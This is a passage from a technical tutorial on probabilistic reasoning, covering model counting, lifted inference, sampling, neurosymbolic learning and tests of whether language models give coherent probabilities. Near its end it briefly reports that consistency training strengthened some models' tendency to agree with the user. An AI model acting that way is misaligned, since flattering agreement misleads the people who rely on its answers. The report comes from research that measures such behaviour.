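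Step 2 gives the probability of the alarm, 0.45. To find the probability that pump b leaks given the alarm, we set the weight of "b is dry" to zero and repeat the arithmetic, as in the last column, then divide the result by the probability of the alarm. This gives 0.2 / 0.45, or 4/9. If the engineers revise the probability of a leak in a to 0.4, the same four steps give the alarm a probability of 0.529, without compiling the rules again. One further pass backwards through the circuit gives the marginal probabilities of all the atoms. With fifty pumps, the circuit needs only a few operations per pump.

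A formula in this form is called a d-DNNF. For some constraints it is enormous, and its size depends heavily on the order in which the compiler splits the atoms. Stefan Szeider and Alexis de Colnet improved the order by first arranging the atoms that describe the problem, then fitting in the auxiliary atoms added by the translation into logic. They used it to compile the rules for colouring a grid into sentential decision diagrams, a stricter form of circuit. According to Marquis and colleagues, the method handled 12 × 12 grids, while an existing tool's search for an order ran out of time at 9 × 9. The diagrams were 95 to 99.98 per cent smaller than the d-DNNF circuits that an older compiler, c2d, produced. The advantage depends on the constraints being local, and another ordering method works better when each constraint spans a whole row or column.

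### What current counters can do

Programs that count exactly without building a circuit in advance combine three techniques. They learn a new clause from each dead end to avoid repeating it. They split the remaining formula into components that share no atoms and multiply the components' counts. They also cache each component's count to reuse if the component recurs. In a room with fifty pumps, fixing the alarm as sounding leaves fifty separate components with two options each, so the counter multiplies fifty small numbers instead of listing 2⁵⁰ worlds. Some recent counters also recognise components that differ only in the names of their atoms, so they need to count only one of the fifty pump components.

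The field has held an annual competition since 2020, with tracks for plain and weighted counting and for counting only the distinct settings of some chosen atoms. Soos and Meel (2025), in *Engineering an Efficient Probabilistic Exact Model Counter*, tested their program Ganak2 on 1,600 problems from past competitions, with a limit of one hour each. It solved 1,121, compared with 1,032 for the best previous approach. Ganak2 is probabilistic because it caches a short fingerprint of each component instead of the component itself, so there is a tiny chance that it confuses two components and returns a wrong count.

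Ordinary bugs are a bigger worry, and Marquis and colleagues describe them as still quite prevalent in counters. Some counters therefore produce a log of their reasoning that a much simpler program can check. Counters can also repeat work across similar queries. The planning tool PlanPilot restarts its counter for each question, although successive questions usually differ in a single atom. A developer of the counter suggested keeping it running to reuse its cache.

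If a world includes real quantities, the count becomes a volume. Suppose pumps a and b leak at independent rates, uniform between 0 and 1, and the alarm sounds if the rates total more than 1.5. The worlds where it sounds form a triangle with area 0.125, which is the probability of an alarm. The program ttc, which Arijit Shaw presented at the same meeting, handles larger cases by covering the region with overlapping convex shapes and computing the volume of their union.

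### Counting by symmetry

Lifted inference reasons about groups of interchangeable objects without grounding the rules. Suppose that n people obey the hard constraint "friends of smokers smoke":

∀x ∀y (Smokes(x) ∧ Friends(x, y) ⇒ Smokes(y)).

Friendship need not be mutual here, and people may count as their own friends, so there are n² possible friendships. If k people smoke, the rule forbids the k(n − k) friendships that run from a smoker to a non-smoker and leaves the rest free. The k smokers can be any of C(n, k) groups, so the number of allowed worlds is

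Σ C(n, k) × 2^(n² − k(n − k)), for k from 0 to n.

For three people, the sum is 512 + 384 + 384 + 512 = 1,792, out of 2¹² = 4,096 worlds. For twenty people, the sum has only 21 terms, although there are about 2.7 × 10¹²⁶ worlds.

Adding weights takes almost no extra computation. If smoking has weight ln(1/4), each term is also multiplied by (1/4)ᵏ, and the total for three people is 512 + 96 + 24 + 8 = 640. A given person smokes with probability (32 + 16 + 8) / 640 = 0.0875. Without the rule, the probability would be 0.2.

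In 2014, Guy Van den Broeck, Wannes Meert and Adnan Darwiche completed a proof that this kind of counting can be done in time polynomial in the number of objects for every sentence with at most two variables. Ondřej Kuželka extended the result to sentences that include counts, such as "every pump feeds exactly two tanks". Later work also allows the condition that one relation puts the objects in a single order or arranges them as a tree.

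No general method exists for sentences with three variables. In 2015, Paul Beame and colleagues constructed a three-variable sentence whose worlds are as hard to count as any #P problem that takes only a number as input. Some three-variable sentences can still be lifted, but Beame's group listed as open the very common sentence "if x supplies y and y supplies z, then x supplies z".

All these results require every object to have the same weights, and information about individual objects can destroy this symmetry. The sentence "some leaking pump stands above some faulty socket" has two variables, so lifting works if all pumps share one leak probability, all sockets one fault probability, and all pairs one probability of being above each other. Nilesh Dalvi and Dan Suciu proved that the problem is #P-hard if each of these has its own probability, as in a database of uncertain facts. Evidence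 can also destroy the symmetry. Learning who smokes only divides people into smokers, non-smokers and those not yet known, but learning who is friends with whom can distinguish every person from every other.

In their letter to Communications of the ACM, Domingos and colleagues cited lifted algorithms to dispute Russell's claim that Markov logic works on a network of groundings. Such algorithms exist, but detailed data about pairs of people may leave them little symmetry to use.

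### Sampling, and worlds that a walk can't reach

When exact counting takes too long, the usual alternative is Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk over worlds. A simple version repeatedly picks an atom at random and redraws its value given the values of all the others. Each step takes little computation because it uses only the rules that mention that atom. In the long run, the fraction of time the walk spends in worlds where a sentence is true approaches the sentence's probability, provided the walk can get from any allowed world to any other.

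A rule that exactly one of two pumps leaks violates this condition, as the previous section showed, and the wiring rule comes close to violating it. In the five-world model, a walk from "all dry, alarm silent" to a world with a leak has to pass through the false alarm. When both pumps are dry, the alarm sounds with probability 1/56, and the walk redraws the alarm on one step in three, on average, so it leaves the silent world about once in 168 steps. If false alarms happened on one dry day in a million, it would leave about once in three million steps. If they never happened, the hard constraints would split the worlds into two unconnected parts.

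MC-SAT, which Hoifung Poon and Domingos published in 2006, avoids this by choosing a whole new world at each step:

1. Start from any world that satisfies the hard constraints.
2. Go through the soft rules that are true in the current world, and make each one temporarily hard with probability 1 − e^(−w), where w is its weight.
3. Pick the next world from all those that satisfy both the permanent and the temporary hard constraints, with equal chances, and return to step 2.

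In the machine room without false alarms, the alarm sounds exactly when a pump leaks. The soft rules are "a is dry" with weight ln(7/3) and "b is dry" with weight ln 4. In the silent world, the first rule becomes hard with probability 4/7 and the second with probability 3/4. The next world therefore has a leak in a with probability 3/7 × 1/2 = 3/14 and a leak in b with probability 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, so the walk leaves the silent world with probability 5/16. The walk also gives the right probabilities. Pump a goes from leaking to dry with probability 1/2, so when a leaks 30 per cent of the time, the flows in the two directions balance, because 0.3 × 1/2 = 0.7 × 3/14.

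The hard part is now step 3, choosing evenly among all the worlds that satisfy a set of constraints. MC-SAT relies on a randomised solver that only approximates equal chances. Later samplers use hashing, which comes with a guarantee. They add random parity constraints, such as "an even number of these atoms are true", each of which removes about half the worlds. When only a few are left, a solver lists them and the sampler picks one at random. The same method gives an approximate count. If 37 worlds remain after 20 parity constraints, there were about 37 × 2²⁰, or 39 million, to begin with. Kuldeep Meel's tutorial at the 2026 meeting describes such methods as the first practical tools for large problems with rigorous guarantees. Marquis and colleagues report that exact counters have often outperformed them in recent years, although approximation works well for very large problems and for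 counts over chosen atoms.

A stuck walk is hard to notice because its estimates look stable. The standard check is to run several walks from very different worlds and compare them. If the model has no false alarms, a one-atom walk that starts in the silent world gives a probability of 0 that pump a leaks, while one that starts with a leak gives 0.30 / 0.44, or about 0.68. The correct answer is 0.3. The R-hat statistic summarises the comparison and is close to 1 if the walks agree and larger if they differ. If all the walks start in the same part of the set of worlds, however, they agree but are all wrong. It therefore also helps to test the sampler on a small version of the model, for which a circuit gives the exact answer.

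In BLOG models, a world may also contain infinitely many objects, so the sampler works with partial worlds, which include only the variables that can affect the evidence or the query. *Unifying Logic and Probability* reported in 2015 that general-purpose sampling for languages like BLOG was still too slow for most real applications. The article suggested compiling a dedicated sampler for each model, which had made BLOG more than 100 times faster in experiments. It also suggested redrawing tightly linked variables in the same step, such as a leak and the alarm in the pump example.

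### Limits on every method

Some questions have no general algorithm. Consider a program that simulates another program and sounds an alarm if the simulated program ever stops. It makes no random choices, so the alarm has probability 0 or 1. A method that computed this probability for every such program would solve the halting problem, which Russell mentioned in his reply to Domingos and colleagues and which no algorithm can solve. Running the simulation isn't enough, because a program that hasn't stopped yet may still do so. Computing conditional distributions can also be impossible when the quantities are real numbers. With finitely many named objects and no unbounded loops, an exact answer can always be computed in principle, although it may take too long.

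Rules that generate new objects cause the same problem. If every pump has a backup pump, grounding produces the backup of pump a, the backup of that backup, and so on forever. *Structure-Preserving Uncertainty Propagation in First-Order Proof Search* (Tammet, 2026) describes a prover called GK that searches for proofs without grounding, within a time limit, and marks the calculations it knows to be incomplete. Its numbers measure how strongly the proofs it found support a conclusion, not the probability that the conclusion is true. For example, if one source says with confidence 0.5 that something is a bird and another says with confidence 0.5 that it isn't, GK counts no support for the conclusion that it flies.

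For finite problems, researchers wanted more precise estimates than "probably not polynomial", and many assumed the exponential time hypothesis. The hypothesis is that, for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs 2^(cn) steps for some formulas with n atoms. 3-SAT is the problem of finding a world that satisfies a list of clauses with three literals each (a literal is an atom or its negation). OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, explains that OpenAI's algorithm takes 2^(n log log n / √log n) steps, up to constant factors in the exponent.

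OpenAI's algorithm counts the solutions as well as finding one, and *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) presents another that does the same. These algorithms rule out the counting version of the hypothesis too, which a faster search alone might not have done, because counting is harder than finding one world. Lower bounds for counting that assumed either version have therefore lost their support, though Fortnow points out that they may still be true. The new algorithms don't help with most other hard search problems, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many atoms.

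The refutation doesn't affect anyone running a model counter today. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026) that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the clause-learning methods of practical solvers.

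Valiant's and Toda's theorems do not depend on the hypothesis, and neither do the undecidability results or the hardness of Beame's three-variable sentence. The two theorems show that a polynomial-time counting algorithm would make a very wide range of other problems easy. Fortnow confirms in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that nobody knows whether such an algorithm exists.

In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI proved, without relying on any unproven assumption, that no polynomial number of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of an n × n matrix. Anthropic's lower bound on the number of operations is 2 to the power of a constant times (log n)^(4/3). Aaronson (2026) notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the best known method takes about 2ⁿ, which is still far above that bound. The theorem applies directly to knowledge compilation, because a compiled circuit consists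 of additions and multiplications. If each pairing of a technician with a pump has its own weight, the weighted count of complete assignments is a permanent, so no circuit of polynomial size can compute it for all weights. Mark Jerrum and Marc Snir proved in 1982 that circuits without subtraction, like the four-step one above, must grow exponentially to compute the permanent. A program that isn't restricted to adding and multiplying might still be faster.

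### Choosing a method

| Model | Method to try first | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 20 yes-or-no atoms | Add up all the worlds | Each further atom doubles the work |
| Named objects, hard rules and many queries | Compile a circuit | The circuit may be enormous |
| Named objects and one or two queries | An exact counter such as Ganak2 | It may not finish, and bugs are common |
| Many interchangeable objects and rules with two variables | Lifted inference | Data about particular pairs destroys the symmetry |
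| Hard rules, too large for exact counting | Hashing, or MC-SAT for weighted rules | MC-SAT only approximates equal chances |
| Soft rules only | A random walk that redraws one atom at a time | High weights can trap it almost as firmly as hard rules |
| Unknown objects or arbitrary programs | Sampling with steps designed for the model | Compare walks from different starting worlds |

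## Combining neural networks and language models with logical constraints

So far, people have supplied the probabilities, such as the engineers' 0.3 and 0.2 for the pumps, and the programs have worked out the rest. But the evidence of a leak may be a photograph, and nobody can write rules that turn pixels into a probability. A neural network can learn to do this from examples, but we then have to make its outputs obey the hard constraints. Large language models can produce a probability for almost any sentence, but nothing guarantees that the probabilities of related sentences are consistent with each other.

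### Neural facts

*DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) extends ProbLog so that a neural network can supply the probability of a fact. In the machine room example, a network would take today's photograph of pump a as input, and its output would replace the 0.3. The rule "alarm :- leaks(X)" and the definition of the possible worlds stay the same.

The standard example uses images of handwritten digits from a collection called MNIST. For each image the network gives ten probabilities, one per digit, and a single rule defines the sum:

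```
addition(X,Y,Z) :- digit(X,A), digit(Y,B), Z is A+B.
```

Each training example is a pair of digit images labelled only with the sum of the two digits. For example, *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) uses images of a 3 and a 2 with the label 5.

Suppose a half-trained network gives the first image probability 0.7 of being a 3 and 0.3 of being a 5, and the second image 0.6 of being a 2, 0.3 of being a 7 and 0.1 of being a 0. The correct label is the sum, 5, which can come from 3 + 2, with probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, or 5 + 0, with probability 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. The program therefore gives the correct label probability 0.45. Training adjusts the network to raise this probability. Given that the sum is 5, the first image is a 3 with probability 0.42 / 0.45 ≈ 0.93, so training pushes the network's 0.7 for a 3 up towards 0.93 and its 0.3 for a 5 down towards 0.07.

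To find how much to adjust the network, DeepProbLog computes the derivative of every number in the compiled circuit along with the number itself, then passes the derivatives to the network's usual training procedure. Once trained on single digits, the same network can add longer numbers without further training. A plain network that sorts pairs of images into the 19 possible sums can't do this, because it has no output for a single digit.

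### Penalising broken rules

In other applications a network predicts several things at once, and a rule connects the predictions. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, add a penalty to the training objective:

semantic loss = −log (total probability of the worlds that obey the rule),

where each output is drawn independently with the probability the network gives it. Suppose a network predicts a leak in a with probability 0.3, a leak in b with 0.2 and an alarm with 0.5. The worlds that obey the wiring rule then have total probability 0.78, as in the first section, and the penalty is −ln 0.78, or 0.25. If the network raises the alarm's probability to 0.9, the total becomes 0.56 + 0.44 × 0.9 = 0.956 and the penalty falls to 0.045.

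Xu and colleagues prove that this is the only penalty, up to a constant factor, that satisfies a short list of axioms. Rewriting a rule in an equivalent form therefore never changes the penalty, though it can change penalties based on degrees of truth.

The penalty needs no labels, so a network can also learn from unlabelled images. The rule for these images is that exactly one class is correct. For three classes with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the rule holds with probability 0.58, while for 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 it holds with probability 0.96. The penalty therefore favours confident predictions. It raised accuracy on MNIST from 78.5 to 98.4 per cent when only 100 digits were labelled, but made no difference when all of them were.

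A penalty applies only during training. In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) stress that it allows trade-offs and guarantees nothing about future inputs. ("Neurosymbolic" means combining neural networks with logic.) To guarantee that outputs satisfy a constraint, a program has to check or repair them when the network is in use, or derive them by rule, as DeepProbLog derives the sum. Repairing outputs by conditioning can change other probabilities, as it did for the leaks in the first section.

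Either way, the guarantee covers only the relations between symbols, not whether the network assigns the right symbols to its input. If the network classifies a leaking pump as dry, the program derives that there is no leak and the alarm stays silent, although the wiring rule is satisfied.

### Reasoning shortcuts

The rule can even cause a network to learn such mistakes. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) defines a reasoning shortcut as a case where a network predicts accurate labels that comply with the rules but attaches the wrong meanings to the intermediate symbols.

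The crudest shortcut is to avoid triggering the rule. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) points out that a network can satisfy "if P then Q" by always predicting not-P. A network that labels every pump as dry incurs no penalty under the wiring rule, whatever it predicts about the alarm. Marra and colleagues give a similar example with images of digits. If the network is trained only on the constraint that the first two digits add up to the third, it can read every image as 0, since 0 + 0 = 0.

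Other shortcuts involve real learning. Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, trained a network on pairs of images that each show a 0 or a 1. The label records only whether the two digits differ, so a network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 still gets all the labels right. The network learned to predict the labels in all 20 training runs, but in 11 of them it had swapped the digits, which the accuracy figures do not show.

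The ordinary addition task with known sums doesn't allow a swap, provided one network reads both images and the training data include pairs of the same digit. Two 3s add up to 6, so the network must read a 3 as 3. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries like the one between 0 and 1, and describes a program that finds all the shortcuts a set of rules permits, then adds rules until no shortcuts remain. For the two-digit task, a second label recording whether both digits are 1 would be enough. Van Krieken and colleagues regard labelling the symbols directly as the most reliable remedy, but avoiding the expense of such labels was a main attraction of learning from sums.

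Shortcuts matter most when another task reuses the learned symbols. A driving system that must stop for red lights and pedestrians can learn to classify pedestrians as red lights and still stop whenever it should. If the same network then controls an ambulance, which is allowed to cross red lights, it will not stop for pedestrians.

### The dispute over independence

Most of these systems compute each symbol's probability separately and treat the symbols as independent given the network's input. Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, proved that this assumption pushes networks towards overconfidence.

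In the two-digit task, for example, a network given images of two different digits, with no information about which is which, should assign probability 0.5 each to (0, 1) and (1, 0). Independent outputs can't represent this distribution, because if each image is a 1 with probability 0.5, all four combinations have probability 0.25. The program then predicts "different" with probability 0.5 instead of 1. With independent outputs, "different" gets probability 1 only if the network assigns all its probability to either (0, 1) or (1, 0).

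Faronius and Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, argue that the overconfidence has a different cause. The earlier work, they say, used a reduced version of the semantic loss that learns only from examples that satisfy the rule. They tested this on a traffic light whose red and green lamps must never both be on, using an image of a 1 for a lit lamp and a 0 for a dark one. When they trained DeepProbLog on examples that satisfied the rule and others that broke it, the overconfidence didn't appear. It did appear in a network that made no independence assumption and gave one joint distribution over the four lamp combinations. When several combinations count as correct, training favours whichever starts with the highest probability, so a random initial advantage grows until that combination has most of the probability.

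Van Krieken and colleagues replied in 2025 that the traffic light has no shortcut. Swapping the digits would turn an example with both lamps lit, which breaks the rule, into one with both lamps dark, which obeys it. They prove that for tasks that do have shortcuts, independent outputs can express doubt between the readings only in extremely rare cases. On the two-digit task, their joint network learned to give each reading a probability of 0.5, but they had to change the loss to spread probability evenly over the consistent combinations, so dropping independence isn't enough by itself.

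The theorem holds for a fixed program, but a modeller can change the program. As with the spreading leaks earlier, one extra random fact can create the missing dependence. Suppose the modeller adds a fact "swapped" with probability 0.5 and a rule that reverses every digit the network reports if the fact holds. Reversing both digits never changes whether they differ, so the label stays certain while each reading has probability 0.5. Training several networks and averaging them works similarly. Averaging the 20 runs would assign a probability of 0.45 that an image of a 1 is a 1, which fairly reflects what the labels reveal. Marra and colleagues therefore call independence a modelling choice, though van Krieken and colleagues observe that standard benchmarks come with fixed programs and nobody adds the extra facts.

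### Cost and current uses

Training repeats the weighted model count for many examples, so the hardness results of the previous section apply here too. Marra and colleagues list the main ways to deal with this. Some methods estimate the count from samples, and others rearrange circuits so that graphics processors can evaluate them in parallel. Some algorithms keep a lower and an upper bound on the exact probability and stop when the bounds are close enough. Others train a second network to predict the result of the inference, but the accuracy of its predictions then has to be checked.

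Marra and colleagues also point out that the logical part doesn't have to be differentiable, contrary to a common belief. It only has to return the probability of each symbol given the label, such as the 0.93 for the digit 3, which the network can use as its training target. Any inference engine can compute these probabilities.

They see the most promise in efficiency, enforced constraints, certification and explanations, and doubt that academic groups can compete with companies to build the next "killer app". One of their examples is protein design. A protein may need exact numbers of certain amino acids and a particular charge. Sampling from a neural network alone often fails to meet several such conditions at once, so researchers pair the network with a constraint solver.

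### Tests for a language model's probabilities

Language models usually have no program in which to write the rules. A researcher can still ask a language model for the probabilities of several related sentences and check whether any probability model could produce all the answers, without knowing which sentences are true.

| Test | What must hold | Answers about the pumps that fail |
|---|---|---|
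| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | "a leaks" 0.3, "a is dry" 0.6 |
| Conjunction | P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) | "a leaks" 0.3, "b leaks if a does" 0.2, "both leak" 0.15 |
| Entailment | If A entails B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | "a leaks" 0.3, "the alarm sounds" 0.25 |
| Total probability | P(X) = P(Z) × P(X given Z) + P(not Z) × P(X given not Z) | "a leaks" 0.3, alarm if a leaks 1, alarm if a is dry 0.2, alarm overall 0.6 |

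In the last row, the alarm's overall probability should be 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) includes a more basic test of whether one event gets the same probability under two descriptions.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested the law of total probability on seven models in October 2026. The Scientist AI proposal would train a predictor to be consistent in this way, and Potash wanted to know whether ordinary models already are. Each question comes with a short set of records. In one, several news sources have reported on whether a textile plant will close. Careful sources are right 85 per cent of the time and careless ones 55 per cent, and the records show how often each source has been right before, but not which kind it is. The correct probability that one source, a gazette, is careful is 0.258. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if the gazette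 is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall probability must be

0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Potash asked the model for each of these quantities in a separate call, so that no answer could influence another, and combined the parts as in the formula. The gap is the difference in log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), between the model's direct answer and this combination. If the parts combine to 0.307 and the direct answer is 0.35, the gap is about 0.2. Near a probability of one half, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

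A gap can come from unstable answers or a real inconsistency. To separate the two, Potash asked some questions in three wordings and estimated how much of the gap persists across wordings.

| Model | Mean gap | Persistent gap | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 7,200 |
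| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 1,100 |

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most coherent, with direct answers within about two percentage points of the combined ones on average. The persistent gap was clearly above zero for Haiku, Gemini and DeepSeek, and also for GPT-6.1 Sol, though its gap was much smaller. DeepSeek's persistent gap exceeds its mean gap because the persistent figure gives more weight to large errors, and DeepSeek was almost exact on most questions but far off on a few. Gemini and GLM have the same mean gap, but averaging GLM's answers over several wordings would remove most of its gap. The persistent figures rest on only 83 cases, so their margins of error are wide.

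Every model did well when the records gave all the numbers and the task was a simple calculation. The worst results came from claims with several linked parts and verbal evidence such as "almost always correct", where the mean gap was 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. The wording that drew the longest reasoning on a given question produced neither larger nor smaller gaps.

In every model, larger gaps between the direct answer and the combination went with larger errors, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. This partly follows from arithmetic, since two answers that are both close to the truth must also be close to each other. A large gap is still a useful warning because it can be measured without knowing the right answer, but it doesn't show which number to trust. Where the gap was above 0.5, the combination was closer to the truth in 64 per cent of Gemini's cases and 28 per cent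 of Haiku's.

### Which number is the model's probability?

Like Potash, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) used probabilities that models stated in their answers. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, they asked 15 models how likely a share's next-day return was to fall in certain ranges. They measured incoherence by the profit per unit staked that a bettor could guarantee against the answers. One model gave two neighbouring ranges probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833, but gave the combined range 0.8167 instead of their sum, 0.7833. The average guaranteed profit ran from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2.

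In the same study, GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence depended strongly on the prompt. It nearly vanished when the researchers asked about all 14 events in one question, and rose when the prompt mentioned that the user's phone battery was at 70 per cent.

A language model also assigns a probability to each possible next word, so its probability for "yes" is another possible estimate of whether a statement is true. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested Qwen3.8-27B on 480 pairs, each made up of a statement and its negation, whose probabilities should sum to 1. On average, the sum was off by 0.293 when the probabilities were read from the next word and by 0.122 when the model stated them. In 196 pairs, the next-word reading gave "no" for both the statement and its negation. For Jev, a commercial model built to return probabilities instead of text, the sum was off by 0.064.

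A third candidate is how often the model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, mainly tested Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking this way, with 16 answers per question. They compared its confidence on two-step questions with its confidence on the second step alone, after giving it the answer to the first. Confidence in the second step should be at least as high, since anyone who can answer the whole question can answer that step, but it was lower in 31 per cent of cases. The model's stated confidence broke this rule in only 4.9 per cent of cases, but that is because it was nearly always close to 1, which left little room for violations. The 31 per cent may not show inconsistent beliefs, since the frequency of an answer may not measure belief.

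Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, used the models' internal activity instead of their answers. They trained probes, small classifiers that read this activity and estimate whether a model treats a statement as true, false or neither. They applied the probes to 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families. For pairs of statements and their conditionals ("Given x, P"), the median adjustment needed to make the probabilities coherent was between 0.015 and 0.062, depending on the subject. This is the most favourable result of the four studies, but the probes were trained on labelled statements, so some of the coherence may come from the probes rather than the models. The test also covers only two statements at a time. The sizes of the gaps can't be compared directly across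 the four studies because each uses a different scale.

### Calibrated but incoherent, coherent but wrong

A forecaster is calibrated if about 70 per cent of the statements it gives a probability of 0.7 are true, and likewise for every other probability. Calibration is the usual test of a language model's confidence, and it is different from coherence.

Suppose a forecaster gives probabilities every day for three statements, "a leaks", "a is dry" and "b leaks". They are true on 30, 70 and 20 per cent of days, so 40 per cent of the statements are true overall. A forecaster who always answers 0.4 is perfectly calibrated. But the answers for "a leaks" and "a is dry" add up to 0.8 instead of 1, so no probability model can produce them. Matta and colleagues make a related point with a forecaster who always states the same average accuracy. Calibration also depends on the mix of questions, since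 on "b leaks" alone the forecast of 0.4 is twice the true rate.

Conversely, a forecaster who is certain every day that both pumps are dry and the alarm is silent is coherent but often wrong. If the pumps leak independently with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2, at least one of them leaks and sets off the alarm on about 44 days in 100. Andrews and Sarkar give a similar example of a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150 per cent.

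In practice, more coherent models may still tend to be more accurate. Across Andrews and Sarkar's 15 models, the rankings by coherence and accuracy had a correlation of 0.91, although accuracy varied much less than coherence. This doesn't show that making a model more coherent would make it more accurate, since better models may be better at both.

### Training for consistency

One reason to expect a small gain is that moving incoherent probabilities to the nearest coherent ones reduces their total squared error whatever turns out to be true. Suppose a model gives "a leaks" 0.3 and "a is dry" 0.6, when exactly one must be true. The nearest coherent pair is 0.35 and 0.65. If a leaks, the total squared error falls from 0.85 to 0.845, and if a is dry, it falls from 0.25 to 0.245. The gain can be tiny, as it is here, and it doesn't mean that more yes-or-no answers will be right.

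In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with a penalty whenever a bettor could profit from their answers to a statement and its negation, or to the same question in two formats. In the first experiment, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy on facts averaged 79 per cent, against 86 per cent for ordinary training on facts alone. Two of the four runs collapsed into easy forms of consistency, such as answering 0.5 to everything or giving extreme answers that agreed with each other but not with the facts.

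Adding a term that compared some answers with known truths mostly prevented this. Over ten runs, the typical guaranteed profit on negations fell from 0.28 under ordinary training to 0.0015. Accuracy was 84.8 per cent, against 83.2 under ordinary training, a difference well within the variation between runs. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the negation errors disappeared, but one run in four fell to 51 per cent accuracy on facts. The untrained model had also looked nearly coherent on most measures, partly because it was almost certain about everything.

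On this evidence, training for consistency makes a model's probabilities agree with each other but doesn't reliably make them more accurate, and it can do harm if nothing in the training favours true answers. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should train for consistency much more widely, but they also recommend combining it with a loss based on correct answers. They warn that, in experiments on specially prepared models, consistency training strengthened a model's tendency to agree with the user.

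## General laws and sentences nobody has yet proved

The engineers of the machine room assumed the wiring rule and gave every exception probability zero. Suppose a newcomer wants to learn the rule from the log instead. She numbers the leaks 1, 2, 3 and so on in an endless sequence, and asks how probable the law "the alarm sounds at every leak" is, given that it sounded at each of the first 20. Adding up the probabilities of possible worlds gives an answer for any probability model, but for many natural models that answer is zero, however long the log becomes.

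### Why endless laws get probability zero

Suppose first that the alarm responds to each leak independently with probability 0.99. It responds to 100 leaks in a row with probability 0.37 and to 1,000 in a row with probability 0.00004. The law entails every such run, so it is at most as probable as each of them. The probability of a run approaches 0 as the run gets longer, so the law has probability 0. The same argument works for any response rate below 1.

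The newcomer may not know the response rate, in which case she can learn about it. If she treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the first n leaks all set off the alarm with probability

∫₀¹ θⁿ dθ = 1 / (n + 1).

After 20 favourable cases, the next leak sets off the alarm with probability (1/22) / (1/21) = 21/22, or about 0.95. But the probability that the next m leaks all set it off is 21 / (21 + m), which is 0.5 for the next 21 leaks, about 0.02 for the next 1,000, and approaches 0 as m grows. The law still has probability 0, as it would after 20 million favourable cases, because any rate below 1 makes an exception certain eventually, and a uniform belief gives probability 0 to a rate of exactly 1.

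The remedy is to reserve some probability for the law itself. Suppose she gives the law 0.1 and spreads the remaining 0.9 evenly over the rates as before. After 20 favourable cases the law has probability

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/21) = 0.7,

and this figure is exact. The table compares three starting points.

| Leaks so far, all with an alarm | Law, starting at 0 | Law, starting at 0.001 | Law, starting at 0.1 |
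|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0.021 | 0.700 |
| 200 | 0 | 0.168 | 0.957 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.909 | 0.999 |

One leak under a silent alarm sends every entry to 0 for good, which is right, because it refutes the law.

### Carnap's zero and Hintikka's reply

Carnap's family of probability functions, mentioned earlier, contains the uniform case. If the alarm has sounded at s of n leaks, his rule gives the next leak an alarm with probability

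(s + λ/2) / (n + λ),

where λ is the family's parameter. A large λ means slow learning, and λ = 2 gives the 21/22 above. For every positive λ, the probability of an unbroken run of n alarms shrinks towards zero, roughly in proportion to 1 / n^(λ/2). No amount of favourable evidence can therefore raise a law about an endless domain above zero.

Carnap accepted this result but argued that people who rely on a law rarely need it to hold everywhere. An engineer who builds a bridge needs the laws of physics to hold for that bridge, not for the whole universe, so the relevant probability is that the law will hold in the next instance.

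This works for one leak or a few, but less well for a decision that covers many cases, even finitely many. Suppose the plant's owner wants to know whether the alarm will catch all of the next 1,000 leaks. After 20 favourable cases, the uniform prior gives this a probability of 0.02, while the prior that reserves 0.1 for the law gives 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.02, or about 0.71. Giving the law zero probability therefore has practical consequences, even though the two priors almost agree about the next leak.

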